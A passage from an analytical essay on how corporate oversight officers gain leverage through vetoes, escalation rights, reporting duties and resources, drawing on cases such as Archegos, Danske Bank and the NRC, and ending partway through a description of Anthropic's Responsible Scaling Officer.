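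If the risk manager himself earns 1.5 times as much when the riskier asset succeeds, the trader's limit falls from 2.25 to 1.5, the same as with no risk manager. Her limit is also about 1.5 if the risk manager is on flat pay but the signal is right only 55% of the time. In the model, independent oversight is therefore weakest when the danger is ambiguous, as it was with the foam on Columbia.

Landier and colleagues also consider charging more for capital when an investment goes against the signal. In their model, a large enough surcharge always restores the trader's good behaviour, but the bank has to know the risk to price it. Market prices may move too little to reveal the risk, and some banks did not try to price it. The Swiss bank UBS, which lost billions on American mortgages, passed its cheap funding on to its trading businesses without adjusting for how they used it.

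In the last version of the model, the trader can offer the risk manager a side payment in exchange for approval, such as help getting a lucrative job on the trading floor. Side payments can turn an effective risk manager into an ineffective one. This becomes more likely as the gap between the trader's and the risk manager's rewards from the riskier asset widens, because a trader with more to gain can offer more. Flat pay for risk managers therefore removes one conflict of interest but can make a trader's offer more tempting.

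The model contains no data on how often any of this happens, and real risk managers can do more than approve or reject a single asset. It implies that a bank cannot fix oversight by changing only the risk manager's job. The bank may also have to limit how much traders gain from the risks the manager is supposed to stop.

### Delay, caution and leaving safety to others

Vetoes take time, and a delay can lose a firm business to faster competitors. *Risk Management Failures* (Bouvard and Lee, 2016) models financial firms that race each other to trading opportunities. The more a firm has to hurry, the more it loses by managing risk carefully. A firm that abandons careful risk management can move faster, which puts more time pressure on its rivals, and they may abandon it too. Each firm is acting in its own interest, but together they end up worse off. This is a good argument for imposing the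 same checks on all competitors, because a firm that adopts a veto alone loses business. But this is only a model, and many decisions are less urgent than a trade.

A company can reduce delays by giving the officer a deadline. But if her silence past the deadline counts as consent, the company has turned her co-signature into a veto, and managers can get plans through by sending her twenty at once. It would be safer to have the board or a deputy decide on any plan she hasn't answered in time.

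Over-caution is a more serious objection. An officer may lose her career for approving a disaster, but nobody blames her for blocking a good product. Even honest mistakes block many safe releases when most proposals are safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 releases are unsafe. With the illustrative error rates, one signatory passes 15 unsafe releases and blocks 95 safe ones. Two independent signatories pass between four and five unsafe releases but block about 180 safe ones. The second signature therefore blocks about eight more safe releases for each additional unsafe one it stops.

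Vetoes belong on decisions where the harm could be severe or hard to reverse. Blocking some safe projects is worthwhile if an unsafe release could sink a submarine, but not if it would only put a typing error in a brochure. A company can also ask the officer who holds the veto to give written reasons for each refusal, and let the board overrule her quickly. This makes her more careful about blocking safe projects, but it also exposes her to more pressure.

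Managers may also stop worrying about safety once somebody else has to approve it. If the plant manager knows that the safety engineer will inspect the valves, he may not look at them himself, and she may assume that he has. In the two-signatory example, if each relies on the other and misses 55% of unsafe releases instead of 30%, together they pass about 30%, the same share that one careful signatory would pass alone.

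The nuclear rules address this by letting a plant's owner delegate quality assurance work but not responsibility for it. Under SUBSAFE, the programme manager must personally attest, in front of the technical authority and the safety office, that the submarine is fit to go to sea, so he cannot later claim that safety was their job.

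## Escalation rights and reports to outside authorities

An officer who cannot stop a plan herself may be able to take the disagreement to someone who can. Most oversight officers have some formal right to do this. The leverage this gives them depends largely on what the rule requires after the warning arrives.

### The parts of an escalation rule

Suppose a bank's risk manager believes the property desk has lent too much, and the head of lending disagrees. If the trigger is discretionary, she can go to the board whenever she sees fit, but he will probably take it as an accusation. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, left his protest unsent for a similar reason. With an automatic trigger, every breach of the lending limit lasting more than ten days goes to the board, and she can truthfully tell the head of lending that she had no choice. That should lower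 d, her chance of losing her job for objecting. But an automatic trigger catches only the dangers that somebody thought to measure, so a bank needs both kinds of trigger.

When a bank's oversight staff escalate a concern about a plan from the head of lending, the person who receives it needs the authority to overrule him and should not already be committed to the plan. An outside regulator is less likely to be committed to it, but knows less about the bank and can act only within its legal powers.

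A deadline stops the recipient from putting the matter off. If he must answer in writing, he has to take a position, and he may hesitate to sign a statement such as "we accept this risk because the client is important". With neither requirement, he can stay silent while the lending continues, which favours management.

The rule should also specify whether lending stops until the officer gets an answer. If lending continues, a slow answer has the same effect as a refusal. Stopping it gives the officer a temporary veto, with the usual drawbacks of delay. A bank could compromise by freezing only new loans for a week.

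A written record shows a later board, supervisor or court who knew what and when. It protects the officer if she was right and makes the recipient more careful.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a New York firm that invested Bill Hwang's fortune. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse let it bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which the bank paid Archegos any gains on the shares and Archegos paid the bank for any losses. Archegos had to put down collateral, called margin, in case it could not pay. In 2019, at Archegos's request, Credit Suisse cut the standard margin on these swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%.

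Credit Suisse had two main limits on how much it could lose if Archegos defaulted. One limit applied to "potential exposure", an estimate of the largest loss, ignoring the most extreme 5% of outcomes. The other applied to "scenario exposure", an estimate of the loss in a simulated market crash, after deducting margin. The bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of its directors commissioned from a law firm, records how far Archegos exceeded both limits.

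| Date | Measure | Limit | Exposure | Multiple of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | $203 million | 10 |
| 15 July 2020 | Scenario exposure | $250 million | $604 million | 2.4 |
| 22 July 2020 | Scenario exposure | $250 million | $828 million | 3.3 |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | $20 million | $528 million | 26 |

The bank responded partly by relaxing the test, which from September 2020 simulated a 20% fall in developed markets instead of 30%. Even then, Archegos was at nearly twice the limit. In early 2021 the credit risk managers lowered Archegos's credit rating and, at about the same time, raised its limits to $50 million and $500 million.

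The credit risk analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that the trading business's own risk team was understaffed and run by a salesman. They pressed the business for months. In February 2021 the credit risk managers proposed that Archegos put down another $1 billion. The trading business replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank eventually got $500 million.

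Credit Suisse also had an automatic trigger. The investment bank's chief risk officer had to approve scenario breaches above $125 million, and the global chief credit officer had to approve those above $1 billion. Raising a limit can prevent such a trigger from applying. In January 2021 Archegos's maximum scenario exposure was $1.46 billion. If the thresholds applied to the excess over the limit, doubling the limit would have cut that excess from $1.21 billion to $960 million, just below the global chief credit officer's threshold. Nothing in the bank's account suggests that anyone raised the limit for this reason, but a safer rule would have let only the global chief credit officer change it.

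The investment bank's chief risk officer co-chaired a new committee on risky clients that discussed Archegos twice, so he knew about it. At the first discussion, in September 2020, the committee set no deadline for ending the breaches, and it did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months. On 8 March 2021 its members learned that the bank's gross exposure to Archegos had reached about $21 billion, roughly four times that of the next-largest client on the swaps desk. They decided to move Archegos to stricter margin rules within a couple of weeks, or else to ask it for $250 million. The proposal that Archegos was already ignoring would have required about $1.3 billion at once.

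The committee could escalate a case to the investment bank's chief executive and the global chief credit officer only if its members could not agree, and in this case they agreed, so it was not escalated. A committee that agrees on a weak plan needs outside scrutiny at least as much as one that is divided. The size or duration of a breach would have been a better trigger than disagreement.

Information also reached other committees without having much effect. The papers of four risk committees mentioned Archegos 45 times in 2020 and 2021, usually on crowded slides with figures four to six weeks old, but the minutes of only eight meetings mention it. The board's papers mentioned it once, on page 47 of an appendix in December 2020, and the directors did not discuss it. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer both remember first hearing of Archegos on the evening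 of 24 March 2021. By then Archegos had said it could not meet the next day's margin call. Earlier that month Credit Suisse had returned $2.4 billion of excess margin to Archegos. The bank lost about $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in $17.4 million of revenue in 2020.

Deadlines might have helped. An internal audit at Credit Suisse in October 2020 found 1,004 open limit breaches. The 180 caused by new trading or changes in collateral had been open for an average of 47 days, and the 824 caused by market movements had been open for an average of 100 days. The auditors blamed the delays partly on the lack of set timelines. The bank had not fixed the problem when Archegos defaulted, and it imposed strict time limits afterwards.

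It is less clear that escalating the case further would have changed the outcome. The head of equities and the investment bank's chief risk officer knew most of the important facts and had considerable authority, but they did little. Executives above them might have treated Archegos as just another of the thousand open breaches. Staff had also stopped trusting the potential exposure figures after the bank changed how it calculated them.

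American rules also require a swap dealer's board or chief executive to review quarterly risk reports that the dealer files with regulators, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. It is not publicly known who was responsible for those reports at Credit Suisse. The bank later punished 23 people and recovered about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos*. Those punished included risk staff as well as business staff, which may teach their successors in risk that staying silent also puts them in danger of punishment.

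### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

An objection can stall even after internal audit has confirmed it. Customers living outside Estonia moved about €200 billion through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *EBA examines Danish and Estonian AML supervision of Danske Bank*. The law firm Danske hired to investigate expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious.

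In December 2013 a manager at Danske Bank's Estonian branch told executives in Copenhagen that the branch was knowingly dealing with customers who had given false information. The group's internal auditors visited early in 2014 and confirmed a central part of his account, that the branch did not know who was really behind some of its customers. The law firm Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank’s Estonian branch* (2018) found that the bank still did not properly investigate the allegations or share them with the board. The bank did not finish closing the non-resident portfolio until about two years after the manager's warning.

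The auditors acted within weeks, so the delay came later. The executives responsible for the branch had a large say in whether to investigate it, nobody had to give the auditors a reasoned answer by a fixed date, and the payments continued. A rule that sent any confirmed allegation of crime straight to the board would have taken that decision away from them.

Reports to outside authorities did not quickly solve the problem either. Estonia's financial regulator found serious weaknesses in the controls at Danske's Estonian branch from 2007 onwards and told the Danish authorities in 2007, 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014, according to Eesti Pank's *Exceptional release of cross border payments made by banks in Estonia*. Danske stopped serving the branch's high-risk foreign customers only after the Estonian regulator issued an order that clearly required the bank to change.

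### The right to an answer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can demand an answer when they disagree with the agency's position on an issue such as the safety of a reactor. Under the procedure for differing professional opinions (NRC, 2023), an employee describes in writing the position she disputes, her own view, and what could happen if the agency rejects it. A panel, normally of three people, then reviews the case. She can nominate candidates for the panel, and one of them should normally serve on it. No panel member should have authority over her, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position.

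The panel's target is to report within 75 working days, and a senior manager then has 30 to send her a decision with reasons. Including the earlier steps, the target for the whole process is 135 working days. She can appeal to the agency's top manager, or in some cases to the commissioners, and the target for that is another 77 working days. If she asks, managers must consider publishing the file once the case is closed.

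The panel's advice does not bind the senior manager, who is normally the head or deputy head of the office that issued the disputed position. The employee must also keep doing any work that the final decision requires. She gets an independent review and a reasoned reply, which make her harder to ignore, although the manager can still overrule her fairly easily.

The procedure doesn't automatically suspend the disputed decision. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case in which one of two emergency generators exploded at a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with a single generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then 62, and staff filed formal opinions against it. Under the current target, an answer could come about four months after the 62 days had ended. Senior officials can act sooner, but only if they agree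 that an opinion appears to raise an immediate danger. The article's subtitle, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong", reflects the view of Lochbaum, who was then a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists.

A separate procedure, called non-concurrence, lets staff object to a document while it is still a draft and easier to change. The NRC has thousands of employees, but an agency chart for 2007 to 2019 shows no more than 25 non-concurrences in any year. Formal opinions seem to be even rarer. Staff may file so few objections because they settle most disputes by talking, as the agency prefers, or because they are afraid to file.

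The evidence on fear of dissenting is mixed. NRC (2014) surveyed the twelve people who had filed formal opinions and still worked at the agency. Of the nine who replied, all said that managers had heard their views, eight said that they had been treated fairly, and seven said that the process had added value to the final decision. These results are encouraging, but the survey left out anyone who had resigned, and three people did not reply. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that staff had described bad consequences from dissenting. The agency acknowledged that even a perception of such consequences could discourage people from raising concerns.

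Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for many years, wrote a 100-page study of reprisals that circulated inside the agency in January 2018. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, read it as evidence that staff were afraid to speak up. The 2023 rules, which draw partly on that study, forbid managers from lowering an employee's appraisal for filing. But an employee whose rating falls after filing may struggle to prove why, as a data protection officer might.

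### The seven-day letter

American inspectors general who find "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must by law report them immediately to their agency's head, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. The agency head may add comments but cannot withhold the report.

Inspectors general seldom send these letters. An agency head who expects one has a strong reason to settle first, for example by handing over files he has refused to release, so the threat alone may often resolve the dispute. But an inspector general may also avoid sending a letter because it would wreck his relationship with the agency or because he doubts that Congress would care, so the number of letters doesn't show how well the threat works.

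In October 2019 the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency wrote in a letter that the agency's chief of staff was refusing to cooperate with an audit and an investigation. The agency's head, Andrew Wheeler, passed the letter to Congress with a legal memo disputing it. Congress and the public learned of the dispute within days, but the letter gave the inspector general no power to compel an answer.

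A related law had a harder test that year, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence agencies' inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, who under that law had seven days to forward it to Congress. The acting director withheld it on the Justice Department's advice that it did not qualify. The inspector general then told the congressional committees that the complaint existed, and the administration released it later that month after a public outcry. A boss can block a report if it can reach an outside body only through him, so an oversight officer needs at least the right to tell that body she has sent one. Trump dismissed this inspector general the following April, and the mass removals of January 2025 will have made the threat of a letter less credible.

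### When the officer must report

Some officers must report outside the firm. British banks must appoint a money-laundering reporting officer, who receives staff's suspicions about customers. If she knows or suspects that a customer is laundering money and fails to tell the National Crime Agency, she can go to prison for up to five years. If the bank wants to make a suspicious payment, she can ask the agency for consent. The bank must then hold the payment until the agency consents or seven working days pass without a refusal. A refusal blocks the payment for up to another 31 days, which a court can extend.

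Canada gives insurers a chance to fix a serious financial problem before the federal supervisor is told. If an insurer's actuary, who estimates what the company will owe its policyholders, finds something that seriously threatens the company's finances and needs correcting, she must report it in writing to the chief executive and the finance director. If she thinks they are not taking suitable action, she must send the report to the supervisor and tell the directors that she has done so.

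A legal duty to report to an outside authority protects an officer better than permission to do so, chiefly because her report no longer looks like a personal choice. An actuary who is merely permitted to go to the regulator has to explain to her colleagues why she did. If the law requires her to go, the chief executive can hardly call her disloyal, and he cannot reasonably ask her to risk prosecution by staying silent. She can also warn him beforehand that she will have to report unless he acts. Laws that impose such a duty also commonly protect her from claims that she breached confidentiality.

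The earlier inequality shows both the benefit and the danger of a duty to report. Without protection, the officer's expected loss from objecting was 4 and her threshold was 20%. Suppose the duty halves her chance of dismissal, because everyone knows she had no choice. Her expected loss from reporting falls to 2. If silence carries a 10% chance of a penalty of 20, her expected loss from keeping quiet is also 2. Her threshold is then zero, and she will report even a suspicion that will almost certainly lead nowhere.

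### Over-reporting and silence

Britain's money-laundering rules appear to have led firms to report too much. The National Crime Agency received more than 800,000 reports of suspicious activity in 2021–22, far more than investigators could examine closely. In 2019 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that fear of personal criminal liability encouraged defensive reporting. In the economist Előd Takáts's model, published in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), raising the fine for failing to report eventually makes the reports less useful, because banks report so many harmless transactions that the authorities cannot pick out the suspicious ones.

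A clearer threshold for reporting helps. British pension law requires actuaries and others to report a breach only if it is likely to be of "material significance" to the regulator, which publishes examples of breaches it does and does not want reported. The officer must still use some judgement, so a manager could pressure her by insisting that a breach is trivial. A company could reduce that pressure by having her log the breaches she does not report, with brief reasons, for the regulator to sample.

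Managers may also stop confiding in an officer who has to report what she learns. Suppose the head of claims at an insurer half suspects that his team has underestimated the cost of flood damage. If the actuary might have to tell the supervisor, he may wait until he is sure before asking her to help him check, and by then the insurer may have sold another year's policies at too low a price. Canada's two-stage duty reduces this risk because the manager can still correct the error without involving the supervisor. But it also gives management time to argue that suitable action is already under way, so the law would work better if it set a date by which the actuary must report any problem that remains unsolved.

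Direct access to files makes the officer less dependent on what managers choose to tell her. It works best for facts that somebody has recorded, such as Archegos's limit breaches, and much less well for doubts that a manager has not yet written down.

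## What the features achieve together, and what they depend on

Companies rarely adopt one of these features alone. A bank that promotes its head of risk to the top management team will probably also pay her more and appoint directors who want to hear from her. Researchers therefore often measure the features together, which can show whether strong oversight goes with better results but makes it hard to tell which features matter.

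### An index of risk management at 72 American banks

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of 72 American bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks, for each year from 1994 to 2009. All were listed companies among the 100 largest, and together they held 78% of the American banking system's assets in 2007. The score combines six measures:

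- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, responsible for the whole company
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the bank's five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
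- whether that committee met more often than the average one that year

The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that makes the score reflect as much as possible of the variation the six measures share. The average score was about 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

Some of the pay data are estimates. Companies had to publish the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in only about one in five cases. For the rest, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the officer earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. They argue that this probably overstates the pay of weak officers and so makes an effect harder to find. The manuscript's summary figures also contain an error. They give the average share of risk committees with an experienced director as 30.7%, which is below the lowest figure for any single year,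 31.1%.

The score mostly measures the risk officer's standing in the company and how much attention the directors paid to risk. None of its six components is a formal right, and it does not record who could dismiss her or whether she could block a trade. An alternative version that also counts whether the main management risk committee reported to the board rather than to the chief executive gave similar results.

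### Results in the crisis and in ordinary years

Ellul and Yerramilli averaged each bank's scores for 2005 and 2006 and compared them with its results in 2007 and 2008, adjusting for size, capital, existing bad loans and other differences. Banks with higher scores had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better share returns and lower tail risk. Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

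A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% less tail risk, an 89% higher return on assets, and an annual share return about 9 percentage points higher. The 89% amounts to only roughly half a percentage point of assets, because the average bank made so little money in those years.

Individual banks fit the pattern only loosely. Citigroup, which needed a government rescue, scored 0.48, well below average. Wachovia scored 0.83, above average, but it nearly collapsed in 2008 and Wells Fargo bought it. Wells Fargo had the highest score, 1.27, and came through the crisis fairly well. In the same years its staff were opening accounts that customers had not asked for, so a bank can evidently manage credit risk well and sales practices badly.

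Ellul and Yerramilli also looked for a decision that risk officers might have changed. Banks with higher scores held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for the very largest banks' disproportionate holdings. An earlier study by Keys and colleagues, which Ellul and Yerramilli cite, examined outcomes closer to individual decisions and found that lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay had lower default rates on the mortgages they made.

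The pattern also held over the longer period from 1995 to 2010. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the next year was about 13% lower. On one of the worst days, a shareholder with $100 in the average bank lost $4.70, so the reduction amounts to about 62 cents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 25%, so the true effect could be trivial or quite large. Comparing banks with each other, rather than each bank with its own past, gave a smaller reduction of about 5%.

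Higher scores were also associated with higher profits in ordinary years, but not with detectably higher share returns. A board that judges its policies by share price would therefore see little reason to strengthen risk management until a crisis.

### Cautious banks or effective risk officers

As with reporting lines, a cautious culture could explain both why a bank has a senior risk officer and why its loans are safer. But a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer to manage them, which would make the officer's effect look smaller than it is.

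Ellul and Yerramilli used the 1998 Russian financial crisis to test whether banks learn from a shock. Banks that did badly in that crisis had weaker risk management in the following years and did not strengthen it more than other banks. Ellul and Yerramilli take this as evidence that a bank's culture changes slowly. The finding also makes culture a more plausible explanation for differences between banks.

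Comparing each bank with its own past controls for culture only if the culture stays the same. A new chief executive might arrive after a bad year, sell the riskiest loans and promote the risk officer. The bank would then become safer just as its score rose, even if the risk officer never changed a decision.

To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. A change in a bank's own attitude cannot have caused what its peers did. The results were in the same direction, though the estimates for tail risk were significant only at the 10% level. The method assumes that whatever led the peers to strengthen their risk management affected the bank's later risk only through its own score. That is debatable, because banks of similar size often share lines of business and face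 similar pressure from supervisors.

Another test used each bank's earlier history to separate cause from effect, and its estimate was more than four times as large as the one from comparing each bank with its own past. The larger estimate deserves little weight because a check on the method's assumptions returned a p-value of 1.000, which often means that a model has too many variables for the check to work.

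Ellul and Yerramilli believe that risk officers restrain risk and that banks also change their risks and controls together. They argue only that the second explanation cannot account for everything. That seems right, but how much the officers themselves reduce risk is still unknown.

They also tried to separate the officer's standing from the board's attention. In the crisis, higher profits were mainly associated with the officer's relative pay, while fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better share returns were mainly associated with an experienced and active board committee. When they compared each bank with its own past, the full score had a detectable link to tail risk, but neither part did on its own. This may be because an officer with standing needs directors who listen, or because the full score, which contains more information than either part, is a less noisy measure.

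Aebi and colleagues, who studied part of the same crisis, found that the risk officer's reporting line mattered but a seat on the executive board did not. Their reporting-line result depends on thirteen banks, so it does little to undermine the larger study.

### Independence and competence in internal audit

Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, tested whether internal audit's independence and competence work separately or only in combination. They concluded that internal audit monitors financial reporting effectively only when it has both.

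A simple calculation shows why that might be. An auditor prevents a false profit figure only if she notices it and then reports it. Let c be the chance that she notices and i the chance that she reports what she has noticed. Then

chance that the problem reaches the board = c × i

Suppose a reform gives the auditor a direct line to the board and raises i from 25% to 75%. If she is skilled and c is 80%, the chance that the board hears of the problem rises from 20% to 60%. If she is a novice and c is 20%, it rises from 5% to 15%, a quarter of the gain with a skilled auditor.

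Ege (2013), in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, a summary of his dissertation, studied a more serious outcome, management misconduct. He used confidential IIA survey data on 617 American companies between 2000 and 2009. He measured internal audit quality by the auditors' experience, certification and training, the size of the function, its relationship with the audit committee, and whether the company used it as a training ground for managers. He counted misconduct when the authorities accused executives of intentional wrongdoing such as fraud or bribery, or when the company settled a shareholder class action.

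In an average year, 9.9% of the companies had misconduct of this kind. A company whose internal audit was one standard deviation better than average was about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have such misconduct, after adjusting for the quality of its board, audit committee and external auditor. When Ege examined competence and objectivity separately, he found that companies with more competent internal audit had less misconduct, but he found no such link for objectivity.

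He also followed companies after their misconduct came to light. During the years of misconduct, their internal auditors had been less competent than those at similar companies. Afterwards the companies hired more experienced and better-certified auditors, but their auditors' objectivity changed no more than it did elsewhere.

Ege's result could partly reflect reverse causation, because an executive who plans to bribe officials has a good reason to keep internal audit small and inexperienced. Even this would suggest that executives fear competent auditors. The data also include only misconduct that somebody discovered, so if good auditors help to expose it, Ege's estimate understates how much they prevent.

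Independence may still be useful even though objectivity had no measurable effect. If Abbott and colleagues are right, independence does little at companies with weak auditors, so its average effect across all companies could be too small to detect.

Other studies disagree about which quality matters more. *Internal audit quality and earnings management*, a study of British companies, recommends that they concentrate on competence. *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* at first found that Malaysian companies with better internal audit had more abnormal accruals, accounting entries that often indicate managers have adjusted the profits. When the researchers excluded companies that outsourced internal audit or had political connections, those with better internal audit had fewer abnormal accruals, and independence was among the qualities that mattered. This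 second result calls for caution because the researchers excluded companies after a surprising first result, though outsourced auditors may well work differently.

*CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence* found high-quality financial reporting only where the chief executive had no part in choosing the chief auditor. This supports the worry that an executive who cannot dismiss an oversight officer will pick a docile one. But companies that keep the chief executive out of the choice probably also have boards that are stronger in other ways.

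### Making oversight somebody's job

A company that wants its managers to take a goal seriously can train them, appraise them on it, or make somebody responsible for it. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared these approaches for workforce diversity at 708 private American workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They used the workplaces' annual reports to the federal government and a survey of when each had adopted each programme.

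For each group, the table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to it changed after a workplace adopted a programme. The odds are the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
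| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Appraising managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |

Kalev and colleagues class the first three programmes as ways of making somebody responsible. The absolute gains were small. At the average workplace that set up a committee, black women rose from 1.4% of managers to 1.8%, and white women from 23% to about 26%.

The effect of appraisals depended on whether a person or committee was responsible for the goal. At workplaces without one, the odds that a manager was a white man rose by about 34% after appraisals began, but this rise disappeared where there was one. Training also helped white women more at workplaces where someone was responsible.

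Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with its own past, so a long-standing commitment to diversity cannot explain the results, but a new one could. A workplace may set up a committee in the same year that its managers decide to promote more women. Personnel managers supplied the dates and may have misremembered events from decades earlier, although the main results held when the researchers used only data from 1990 onward.

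The lesson probably applies to safety too. If everyone shares responsibility for safety but it is nobody's main job, managers with a deadline will tend to put it off, and a yearly training session is unlikely to change that. Both kinds of programme are also prone to decoupling, where an organisation adopts a formal policy but doesn't follow it in practice.

The study is much weaker evidence on whether a safety officer can stop a profitable project. A diversity committee usually tries to widen a search or change a promotion rule, and seldom has to delay a product launch. The committee's results also appear in the workforce figures every year, whereas a safety unit may wait decades for the accident that shows whether it was effective. Kalev and colleagues did not measure whether the diversity staff had a veto or any protection from dismissal. NASA had several safety offices at the time of the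 Columbia accident, so making somebody responsible for safety is clearly not enough.

### Influence without formal power

Some researchers think oversight officers earn most of their influence informally. A 2015 field study by Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two British banks. The two groups had similar formal standing, but one came to influence important decisions across its bank while the other had little influence outside its own specialism. The influential group built tools that other managers could use and stayed involved in interpreting the results.

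Linda Treviño and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2014 from interviews with ethics and compliance officers. The law and outside bodies endorsed the officers' role, but many of their coworkers did not accept it. The officers had to win that acceptance themselves, for example by building relationships and showing that they understood the business.

Both studies examined why some people who already held formal posts did better than others. Their findings show that a formal position is not sufficient, but it may still be necessary. Neither study was designed to test whether informal influence survives a serious conflict without formal features, which is the result that would contradict the case for them.

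In the inequality from the section on dismissal, informal influence mainly raises q, the chance that an objection succeeds, while removal protection lowers d, the chance that the officer loses her job over it. Suppose a trusted risk manager is deciding whether to object to an acquisition that her chief executive badly wants, so her q falls to 10% and her d rises to 60%. With the earlier values of 20 for averting the harm and 10 for losing her job, she expects to gain 2 and lose 6 by objecting, so she keeps quiet. If a removal rule cuts d to 10%, she expects to lose only 1, and she objects. Without her good relations, q might have been 2%, giving an expected gain of only 0.4, and she would have kept quiet even with the rule.

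Informal influence also works earlier than a veto, which usually comes after people have spent months on a plan and do not want to give it up. A manager who uses the risk team's tool to plan a loan may drop a bad idea before anyone has to veto it.

However, an officer who depends on goodwill may protect it by raising only the objections she expects to win. Her colleagues will then accept most of them, and she will look influential while the worst risks go unchallenged. Goodwill can also fail when she needs it most. Before the crisis, David Andrukonis, the risk manager at the American mortgage company Freddie Mac, tried to warn senior managers about the dangers of subprime and similar loans, but he could not restrain those managers.

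The informal view also complicates the evidence on banks. Ellul and Yerramilli treat a risk officer's rank and pay as signs of her power. But a bank may have promoted her because executives already trusted her, in which case her rank and pay reflect influence she earned in other ways. Another bank that gave its risk officer the same title and salary might gain very little.

Executives also pressure officers who have good formal positions. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed chief auditors in North America for the IIA's research foundation and published the results in 2015. More than half said that someone had directed them at least once to leave out or change an important finding. Not all of them necessarily complied, some of the findings may have been wrong, and one such request in a twenty-year career is much less worrying than one a month. But the survey suggests that the pressure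 on auditors is not limited to a few bad companies.

### How strong the evidence is for each feature

The table ranks the five features by how well the evidence supports them, which is not the same as how useful they are.

| Rank | Feature | Best evidence | What it found | What else the feature needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resources | Panel data on banks and companies | Competent auditors went with less misconduct, and well-paid risk officers with active boards went with lower tail risk | Enough independence to report what staff find |
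| 2 | Reporting lines | Experiments, and a comparison of a few banks | Board lines went with better returns, but sometimes with milder warnings | Competent staff, and directors with time to act |
| 3 | Decision rights | Cases, including the US Navy's submarines | Far fewer losses after the Navy divided authority over safety | Information, and protection from pressure on the holder |
| 4 | Escalation rights | Cases, and a very small survey of nuclear regulators' staff | Warnings often reached senior people and then stalled | A deadline, and a recipient with authority |
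| 5 | Removal protection | Court cases and individual dismissals | German officers could fight to keep their posts, while American inspectors general lost theirs | A remedy, and a board or court willing to use it |

The ranking of resources and reporting lines could reasonably be reversed. Experiments isolate causes better than panel data do, and Norman and colleagues showed that a line to the audit committee can change what auditors report. But the experiments have conflicting results and measure judgements about written cases, whereas the panel studies measure losses and misconduct at real companies.

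Even the evidence for resources has a gap. Ege measured the quality of audit staff, and Ellul and Yerramilli measured pay, rank and the board's attention, but neither study tested whether it matters who controls the budget. That part of the argument still depends largely on the NASA case.

Removal protection, decision rights and escalation rights depend most on the other features. Protection from removal doesn't help an officer who knows too little to find problems. A veto is of little use if managers hide the problem or control the holder's promotion, as Boeing's certification staff found. A right to go to the board achieves little if the directors have already decided to side with the chief executive. Resources come closest to working alone, because a competent auditor can persuade a reasonable manager without any special rights. Resources are least likely to be enough when the manager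 already knows about the problem and wants to hide it.

Removal protection ranks last partly because nobody seems to have compared similar officers with and without it. The EU already required board consent to remove heads of risk and has extended that protection to heads of compliance and internal audit, which could make such a comparison possible. A researcher could compare how often each group leaves before and after the change. It would be even better for supervisors to examine whether compliance heads have begun to record more disagreements with management, and whether management has changed more of its decisions.

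## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives its main oversight officer a share in some of its most important decisions. Its published rules do little to protect him from the people who share those decisions, although the current officer is a co-founder and may not need much protection. The rules are part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its AI systems. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023 and issued five new versions between February and July 2026.

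### Six duties

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company must always have a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), a member of staff responsible for implementing the policy. The RSO has six listed duties and may have others:

- proposing changes to the policy when needed
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
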